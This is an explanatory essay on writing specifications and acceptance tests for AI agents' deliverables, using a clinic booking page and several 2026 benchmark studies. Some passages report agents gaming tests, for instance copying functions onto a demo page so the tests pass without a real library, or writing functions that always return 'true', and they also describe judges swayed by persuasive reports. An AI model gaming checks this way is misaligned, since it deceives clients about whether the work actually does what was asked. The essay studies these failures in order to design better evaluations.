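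They also take people's time. The maintainers behind FrontierCode spent more than 40 hours on each of the original 150 tasks, mostly on criteria that would work on any model's solution. A client judging one deliverable needs much less time, and a receptionist could act out the two clinic stories in 15 minutes. If a language model does the judging, an overall verdict may be cheaper than a detailed one. On ASQA and QAMPARI, the overall rubric in Zhang's experiment used fewer tokens (the units of text that model providers charge for) than splitting the reference did.

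Good evidence supports the objection that such verdicts are subjective, since METR's maintainers refused almost a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had merged. METR could measure this noise and correct for it because it had finished work of known quality to mix in. A clinic buying its first booking page has no such work, but it can still agree in advance on what would make it refuse the page, as the FrontierCode maintainers did with their blockers. Those maintainers also tested their criteria by checking whether a deliberately lazy solution could pass and whether a valid but unusual one could fail. Some subjectivity will remain, and the client may want it to, because whether the page is suitable depends partly on the clinic.

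Overall verdicts are also poor at locating faults. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of grading rubrics, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) object that such verdicts reduce many judgments to a coarse signal that gives a model too little to improve on. Clauses locate faults better, which is a good reason to keep them, but an overall verdict can also come with an explanation. METR's maintainers gave a main reason and written comments with each decision. A failed scenario also narrows the search by showing where the failure occurred. In the clinic example, everything worked until the man with the earache looked for Thursday at ten.

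A judge may still approve a deliverable because its presentation is persuasive. Zhang tested a mild form of this by adding a sentence of filler to the candidate answers. It changed at most 10% of the verdicts under the overall rubric and at most 6% when the judge split the candidate answer. With about 50 answers per test, that difference is two answers. The wording of the added sentence made clear that it was filler, so the test reveals little about an agent that has learned what its judge likes. AI evaluators can also be lenient without any persuasion. It is safest for the judge to rely on what the deliverable does, because even a very convincing report about a booking page can't restore the missing Thursday ten o'clock slot.

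## Specifications that join single requirements to a test of the whole

A test of the whole booking page can reveal that slots from cancelled appointments stay empty, but a failed check of a single requirement gives the agent a better idea of where to look for the fault. A clinic that uses both kinds of check needs a rule for combining the results into one decision. Different rules can lead it to accept different pages, even when nobody disputes the results.

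### Four rules and two booking pages

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* lists three ways to score an agent's work: the weighted scores must reach a threshold, every grader must pass, or a hybrid of the two. One hybrid groups the clauses and passes a group only if every clause in it passes. Another treats some checks as gates, which must pass regardless of the other scores.

Suppose the clinic receives two versions of its page and runs ten checks on each.

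| Group | Check | Page A | Page B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking | Lists new slots | Pass | Pass |
| Booking | Lets a patient book one | Pass | Pass |
| Booking | Refuses a second booking for the same slot | Pass | Pass |
| Cancelling | Lets a patient cancel | Pass | Pass |
| Cancelling | Lists the cancelled slot again | **Fail** | Pass |
| Cancelling | Sends no reminder for a cancelled booking | Pass | Pass |
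| Messages | Sends a confirmation within a minute | Pass | **Fail** |
| Messages | Sends a reminder the day before | Pass | Pass |
| Display | Loads within one second | Pass | **Fail** |
| Display | Fits on a phone screen | Pass | Pass |

The four rules reach four different decisions:

| Rule | Page A | Page B |
|---|---|---|
| Accept if at least 80% of the checks pass | 90%, accept | 80%, accept |
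| Accept only if every check passes | Reject | Reject |
| Accept if at least three of the four groups pass | Three pass, accept | Two pass, reject |
| Accept at 80%, with "lists the cancelled slot again" as a gate | Reject | 80%, accept |

Page B is slow, but it fills appointments. Page A has the clinic's original fault. Only the gate accepts B and rejects A. Raising the first rule's threshold to 85% would make things worse, because the clinic would then accept only page A.

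Averaging lets successes make up for failures, which is reasonable for qualities the client would trade against each other, such as speed and appearance. If every check must pass, failing one trivial check fails the whole deliverable. Grouping stops an agent from earning credit for passing only some of the checks in a group, but a group with three failures loses no more credit than a group with one. If the client requires every group to pass, grouping has no effect, because every check must still pass.

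To use a gate, the client must decide in advance which failures are enough to reject the whole deliverable. The gate then catches only the failures its check can detect. A gate on "lets a patient cancel" would not have helped, because both pages pass that check.

Gates also vary in strictness. In one task from *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), an agent writes instructions for a machine tool, and a collision in the simulation sets the score to zero, however close the finished part is to the right shape. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) caps the average at the lowest score on any critical check. If cancelled slots reappeared in only four trials out of ten, an otherwise perfect page would get at most 40%. *PPT-Eval* (2026) rejects the strict rule as too harsh for measuring progress and keeps some credit when a critical check fails. *Anchor* (2026) uses gates because an agent that did nothing would otherwise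 earn partial credit for all the rules it hadn't broken.

A strict gate gives an agent little to learn from. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends gates for training models because they stop a model from earning points for good habits while its answers get worse. But if almost no attempt passes, almost every attempt scores zero and training stalls. A delivery loop can avoid this problem by sending the agent all the separate verdicts and using the gate only to decide whether to accept the work.

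The choice of rule may matter less than the choice of checks. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept a set of criteria and their verdicts fixed, changed only how the scores were weighted and combined, and found that no method gave a consistent improvement. Every method it compared was a form of weighted average, so the result doesn't cover gates. The clinic should still write the check for reopened slots before deciding how much weight to give it.

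### Scoring the package separately

In *DeliverBench*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) scored the parts and the whole separately. With 13 experts, they reconstructed 11 professional projects, such as a refinancing and a set of legal agreements, and divided them into 150 subtasks. The agent works with its own earlier files throughout, while new documents and client feedback keep arriving.

A language model judges the work against 4,313 criteria. Of these, 3,828 apply to single subtask submissions, 313 to agreement between files, and 172 to whether the client can use the complete package. The final score is based on 1,150 of the subtask criteria, reapplied to the finished files, and all the criteria for agreement and for the package. Some projects also have fatal gates, which set the final score to zero.

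Claude Opus 5 had the best final score of the seven systems tested, 65.0 out of 100, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 63.7. Every system scored 11.3 to 18.5 points lower on final delivery than on its subtasks. Final delivery also scored lower than the subtasks in 69 of the 77 individual project runs.

In one financial review, the client corrected a payment from 48.4 million yuan to 42.5 million. GLM 5.2 recorded the correction in a change note but left the old figure in the schedule that fed its calculations. In an audit project, all seven systems dealt with the reviewer's comments directly, but only four passed the check for carrying the changes through to the other affected documents.

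The two scores use different criteria, so the gap between them doesn't measure only failures to combine the parts correctly. Across the systems, average scores ranged from 38.1 to 65.7 for the quality of individual final files, from 50.9 to 73.0 for agreement between files, and from 56.1 to 74.3 for the package. The individual files were the weakest part. Some of their faults are still failures to carry information forward. For example, a schedule that lists an old payment is wrong by itself and also contradicts the change note.

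Two of the 77 packages scored zero, presumably because they triggered a fatal gate. One of the zeros probably kept Kimi K3 out of third place, which matters to anyone choosing a system by its average score. Kimi K3 needed just over 11 on that project to finish ahead of Qwen 3.8 Max, and the other six systems scored between 28 and 42.

### Full marks for the requirements

*VisualArtifactSpec 1.0* (Ouyang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applies the group rule to 211 tasks that ask for presentations, graphics, animations or websites. The stated requirements are worth up to 50 points, divided equally among the groups. With ten groups, the agent loses five points for each failed group, whether it missed one item in the group or all of them. A separate judgment of the work's quality then adds or subtracts up to 50 points, so work of ordinary quality that meets every requirement scores 50.

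The total scores of nine systems ranged from 42.1 to 70.5, and quality accounted for 73.4% of the difference between the best and the worst. Among outputs with full marks on the requirements, the quality adjustment ranged from −5.55 to +25.

One of those outputs was an animation by Kimi K3 meant to teach students about standing waves. It showed three waves, each with a dot marking one point on the curve. Over 16 seconds the waves completed four, eight and twelve cycles, but each dot completed only four, so two of them drifted off their curves. The animation included both the waves and the dots, but no requirement checked that they moved together.

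Ouyang and colleagues also rescored the same work item by item to see what the group rule had changed. Claude Sonnet 5, the weakest system, gained 3.1 points and GPT-6 Astra, the strongest, gained 0.2. The ranking of the systems they compared stayed the same. The stable ranking is reassuring when the benchmark is used to compare systems, but less so for a client who has to accept or reject one piece of work that may score close to the threshold.

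Under this scheme, failing one group does not fail the whole deliverable. An agent that fails one group in ten loses five points, and GPT-6 Astra gained an average of 21 for quality. GPT-6 Astra also judged all the work, including its own, and the researchers leave validation by people and other judges to future research. The quality scores are therefore weaker evidence than the dots that left their curves, which anyone can see.

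### Checks that copy the code

All these rules depend on good checks, and a client who can't write tests will probably ask an agent to write them. *SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents write checks for a single clause, using 291 clauses from 13 open-source Python projects. An agent received each clause with the project's code and a working implementation, then wrote checks and situations to run them in.

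The researchers then ran the checks on three kinds of program:

- the original implementation, which satisfies the clause
- a version with a fault that breaks only this clause and that the project's own tests miss
- at least one other version that satisfies the clause but differs from the original in something the clause leaves open

They call the checks *faithful* if they reject the faulty version and accept all the others. One clause, from the plotting library seaborn, requires a method to return a changed copy of a plot and leave the original alone. The faulty version returns a changed copy but also changes the original. A check that only confirms that the result is a new object would accept the faulty version.

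| Agent | Caught the fault | Rejected a correct version | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode with GLM-5.3 | 74.2% | 15.1% | 62.9% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.8% | 23.0% | 61.9% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | 65.3% | 20.6% | 50.2% |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 66.7% | 26.8% | 45.0% |

If an agent wrote faithful checks for 62% of clauses and its successes were independent, it would write faithful checks for all six of the clinic's clauses only about 6% of the time. That estimate is too low for ordinary work, because the researchers chose faults that existing tests had missed.

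Even when the researchers supplied situations that exposed the missed faults, three of the four agents still failed to detect most of them, because their checks were flawed. Agents tended to check whether a program behaved like the implementation they had seen, rather than whether it satisfied the clause. On a subset of 100 clauses, the share of faithful checks fell by 19 to 31 percentage points when the researchers showed agents the faulty version instead of the original. For Claude Opus 5, it fell from 52% to 21%.

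The clinic's agent would probably write its narrow reading of "free" into its checks in the same way, so a check could target the right behaviour and still expect the wrong result. *FeatureArc* (2026) found a similar weakness in longer projects, where passing its own tests barely predicted whether an agent's work would pass the hidden tests.

This suggests that someone should write the checks before the code exists. SpecGuardBench can't confirm this, because its agents always saw an implementation. The most direct evidence comes from Factory, a company that sells a coding agent. *What it Takes for Coding Agents to Complete Large Software Tasks* (Luan, 2026) describes how its agent rebuilt 24 large programs that it could run but not read. Working alone on gdal, a tool for map data, the agent reproduced 36% of the program's behaviour and stopped because it judged the work finished. In a second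 attempt, a separate validating agent wrote hundreds of test cases before any coding began, and the rebuilt program reproduced 90% of the behaviour.

Factory ran each arrangement only once per program and model, and the arrangement with a validator took far longer. With the model Fable 5, for example, elapsed time rose from 8.5 to 96 hours. Some of the gain surely came from the extra work. But the agent working alone had no time limit, so it seems to have mainly lacked a reason to continue.

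### An evaluator that uses the program

Rajasekaran's account of building whole applications at Anthropic describes a way to agree on checks early without fixing every detail at the start. A planning agent expands a request of one to four sentences into a product description. Rajasekaran kept this description high-level because a wrong technical detail in the plan would spread into everything built on it. The building and evaluating agents then negotiate detailed criteria for each stage, such as the 27 for the level editor.

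The evaluator grades the running program on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality, with a hard threshold for each. In effect, the program must pass each of these broad judgments as well as every detailed criterion.

The game maker was supposed to have a level editor, an editor for drawing characters, character behaviours and a mode for playing the result. The version built by a single agent seemed to have all of these. Rajasekaran discovered only by trying to play that the characters appeared but did not respond to the controls, and nothing on the screen indicated why. This version could have passed a checklist of whether each feature was present.

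The full loop planned 16 features over ten stages and produced a game that Rajasekaran could play, although the character sank into a platform and then reached a wall too high to jump. It also cost more than 20 times as much. This is one comparison, and the loop added a planner, stages and an evaluator at once, so the result doesn't show how much the evaluator contributed.

Besides approving faults it had found, the evaluator tended to test superficially, and even after several rounds of tuning it missed bugs in features deep in the program. Rajasekaran still found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make the building agent critical of its own work.

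When Claude Opus 4.6 came out, Rajasekaran dropped the stages and moved the evaluation to the end of the build. A music production program then took about four hours and cost $124 to build. The evaluator praised its design but reported that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline. After the repairs, the evaluator found that the record button switched on and off without recording anything. It couldn't hear, so it was little help with the music.

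Rajasekaran concludes that an evaluator is worth paying for when the current model can't do a task reliably alone. That limit changes with each model, and a client may not know where it is. One evaluation at the end costs less than ten along the way, but by then a fault in the first feature may have affected all the others.

### The clinic's specification, rewritten

Suppose the clinic has answered the agent's question about late cancellations. It wanted the 24-hour limit only to encourage early notice, and it would rather patients cancel late than not at all. It can now write a specification that includes checks of the whole deliverable.

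| Part | Text | Earlier failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | We want fewer empty appointments. When a patient gives up a time, somebody else should be able to take it. | Clauses that together kept appointments empty |
| Goal | Patients can book any appointment that nobody else holds, without phoning us. | None (as before) |
| Definition | A patient holds a slot from confirming the booking until cancelling it. A future slot that nobody holds is free. | "Free" read as "marked free in the table" |
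| Clause 1 | The page lists free slots. | None (as before) |
| Clause 2 | A patient can book a free slot. | None (as before) |
| Clause 3 | A patient can cancel at any time before the appointment starts. | The 24-hour limit |
| Clause 4 | The page sends a confirmation after each booking. | None (as before) |
| Clause 5 | At seven in the morning on the day before an appointment, the page sends a reminder with a cancellation link, so that patients who can't come cancel while somebody else can take the time. | Reminders that arrived too late |
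| Clause 6 | With 20 people using the page and a year of appointments stored, 95% of pages load within one second. | A speed test on a nearly empty database |
| Invariant 1 | After any series of bookings and cancellations, the list shows every free slot and no others. | The cancelled slot that never reappeared |
| Invariant 2 | No two patients hold the same slot, even if they pick it at the same moment. | The double booking |
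| Invariant 3 | Only the patient who holds a slot gets a reminder for it. | The stray reminder |
| Invariant 4 | Patients cannot see who else has booked. | A page that achieves the goal but publishes names |
| Scenario 1 | On Monday a patient cancels Thursday at ten. An hour later a man with an earache finds that time and books it. On Wednesday he gets a reminder and the first patient doesn't. On Thursday the doctor sees him at ten. | The missing slot and the stray reminder |
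| Scenario 2 | A patient wakes up ill on the day of a four o'clock appointment and cancels at eight. Another patient books the slot at noon and sees the doctor at four. | Refused late cancellations |
| Assumption 1 | Patients can reach the page and use it. | Patients who can't book online |
| Assumption 2 | Anyone who gives up an appointment cancels on the page or tells the receptionist, who cancels it there. | Cancellations that never reach the page |
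| Acceptance rule | Reject the page if any invariant or scenario fails. Otherwise start a trial if at least five of the six clauses pass. Keep the page if other patients take at least 48 of the first 80 cancelled appointments. | Six passes and more empty appointments |

The page must pass every invariant and scenario, but it may fail one clause. A page that can't take bookings would still fail, because neither scenario could finish. Invariant 1 already follows from clause 1 and the definition, but including it makes the agent test the list after cancellations.

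A program can check invariant 1 much more thoroughly than a person can. It generates a thousand random series of bookings and cancellations, keeps its own record of who holds each slot, and compares that record with the page's list after every step. Whoever writes this program should work from the definition of "free", not the page's code.

Only the trial tests the purpose directly. The receptionist used to fill 14 of every 20 cancelled appointments, which would be 56 of 80. If the threshold were 56, a page exactly as good as the receptionist would fail by chance about 45% of the time, assuming that each cancelled appointment has the same independent chance of being filled. With a threshold of 48, that page would fail about 2% of the time, and a page that fills only half of the openings on average would pass about 5% of the time.

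Writing down the two assumptions lets the clinic check them, for example by counting how many patients don't turn up, but they may still be wrong. The specification also can't detect a failure to serve a purpose the clinic hasn't thought of, though staff have about four weeks during the trial to notice one.

### Which tests the agent should see

In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two agents to rebuild a table component for websites as a reusable library. The 222 tests involved clicking on a page, so they ran on a demonstration page that was supposed to use the library. In six runs without access to the tests, the agents built real but unfinished libraries, which each passed between 148 and 189 tests.

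In another 12 runs, the agents could run the tests and see the test names and results, but not the test code. In 11 of these runs, the agents ran the tests and passed 221 or 222 of them. But in seven of those 11, the demonstration page had its own copy of at least one function, such as sorting, and the library's version was unused or missing. One agent wrote everything in a single file of 1,758 lines and delivered no library. In another run, the researchers disabled the library's code for resizing columns, and the page still passed all 29 resizing tests.

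Hiding the tests would have prevented this, but each run would then have missed at least 33 behaviours. The other four runs, all with Claude, delivered a working library that passed all 222 tests, so access to the tests did help. The client had asked for a reusable library, but no test checked for one. The researchers' own method of disabling the library would make a good acceptance check, with the work rejected if the demonstration still passes.

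Other evidence favours showing some tests. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), two models did 4 to 5 percentage points better when they could see the tests for earlier requests. The tests helped partly by protecting existing functions and partly by revealing names that later work relied on. SpecBench's experiment with visible composition tests had mixed results.

One reason to hide tests from agents is that they may pass them in useless ways. StrongDM, a software company, has an experiment in which agents write all the code, and it found that they took shortcuts such as writing a function that always returns "true". It now often keeps its end-to-end scenarios outside the codebase, where the agents can't rewrite them. Willison traces the idea to Kaner's scenario testing. StrongDM also replaced the single pass or fail with an estimate of the share of runs through the scenarios that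 would satisfy a user. That suits software whose behaviour varies from run to run, but an average could again hide a fatal failure.

A client can show the agent some of the tests and hide the rest to measure the result. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026) makes 40% to 70% of the tests visible. In production, when a hidden test fails, the client moves it to the visible set so that the agent can work on it. The client then needs a new hidden test, because the old one no longer shows whether the agent's solution is general.

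Hidden tests should check only requirements that the agent has been given. Anthropic's guide to evaluations recommends making everything a grader checks clear from the task description. The clinic should therefore give its agent the whole specification, including both scenarios, and hold back only variations on them that test invariants stated in the specification. In one variation, the first patient cancels after the reminder has gone out. In another, two patients cancel and each books the other's slot.

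If a hidden test fails, the clinic can report what happened and which invariant was broken without revealing the test. Factory's validator gave the building agent similar reports, which named weak areas of the program but not the cases that exposed them. Naming the invariant matters because agents told only about a symptom often repair only the symptom.

### When single requirements are enough

Some jobs don't need any of this. Suppose the clinic asks an agent to copy 300 paper registration forms into a spreadsheet. Each row is right or wrong by itself, the clinic knows exactly what it wants and won't change its mind, and the receptionist can correct a wrong phone number in a minute. Checking each row is enough, perhaps along with a check for duplicates.

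The job changes if any of these conditions fails. If the spreadsheet will also send each patient a bill, a wrong row can affect other work and is harder to undo. If the clinic isn't sure what it will use the spreadsheet for, the spreadsheet may lack a column the clinic needs even if every row is correct. Good contracts between parts, which somebody has to write, can make a larger system behave more like the spreadsheet.

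A rough calculation can often show whether a test of the whole is worth running. Acting out the two scenarios takes the receptionist about 15 minutes, which costs the clinic perhaps $8. The original fault left 14 more appointments empty each week, a weekly loss of $840 if each appointment is worth $60. Even if the staff would have noticed the fault within a week, the scenarios are worth running when the chance of such a fault is above about 1%. For a page that only displays the opening hours, a fault might cost $10 before somebody corrects it, so 15 minutes of testing is worthwhile only if the page is very likely to be wrong.
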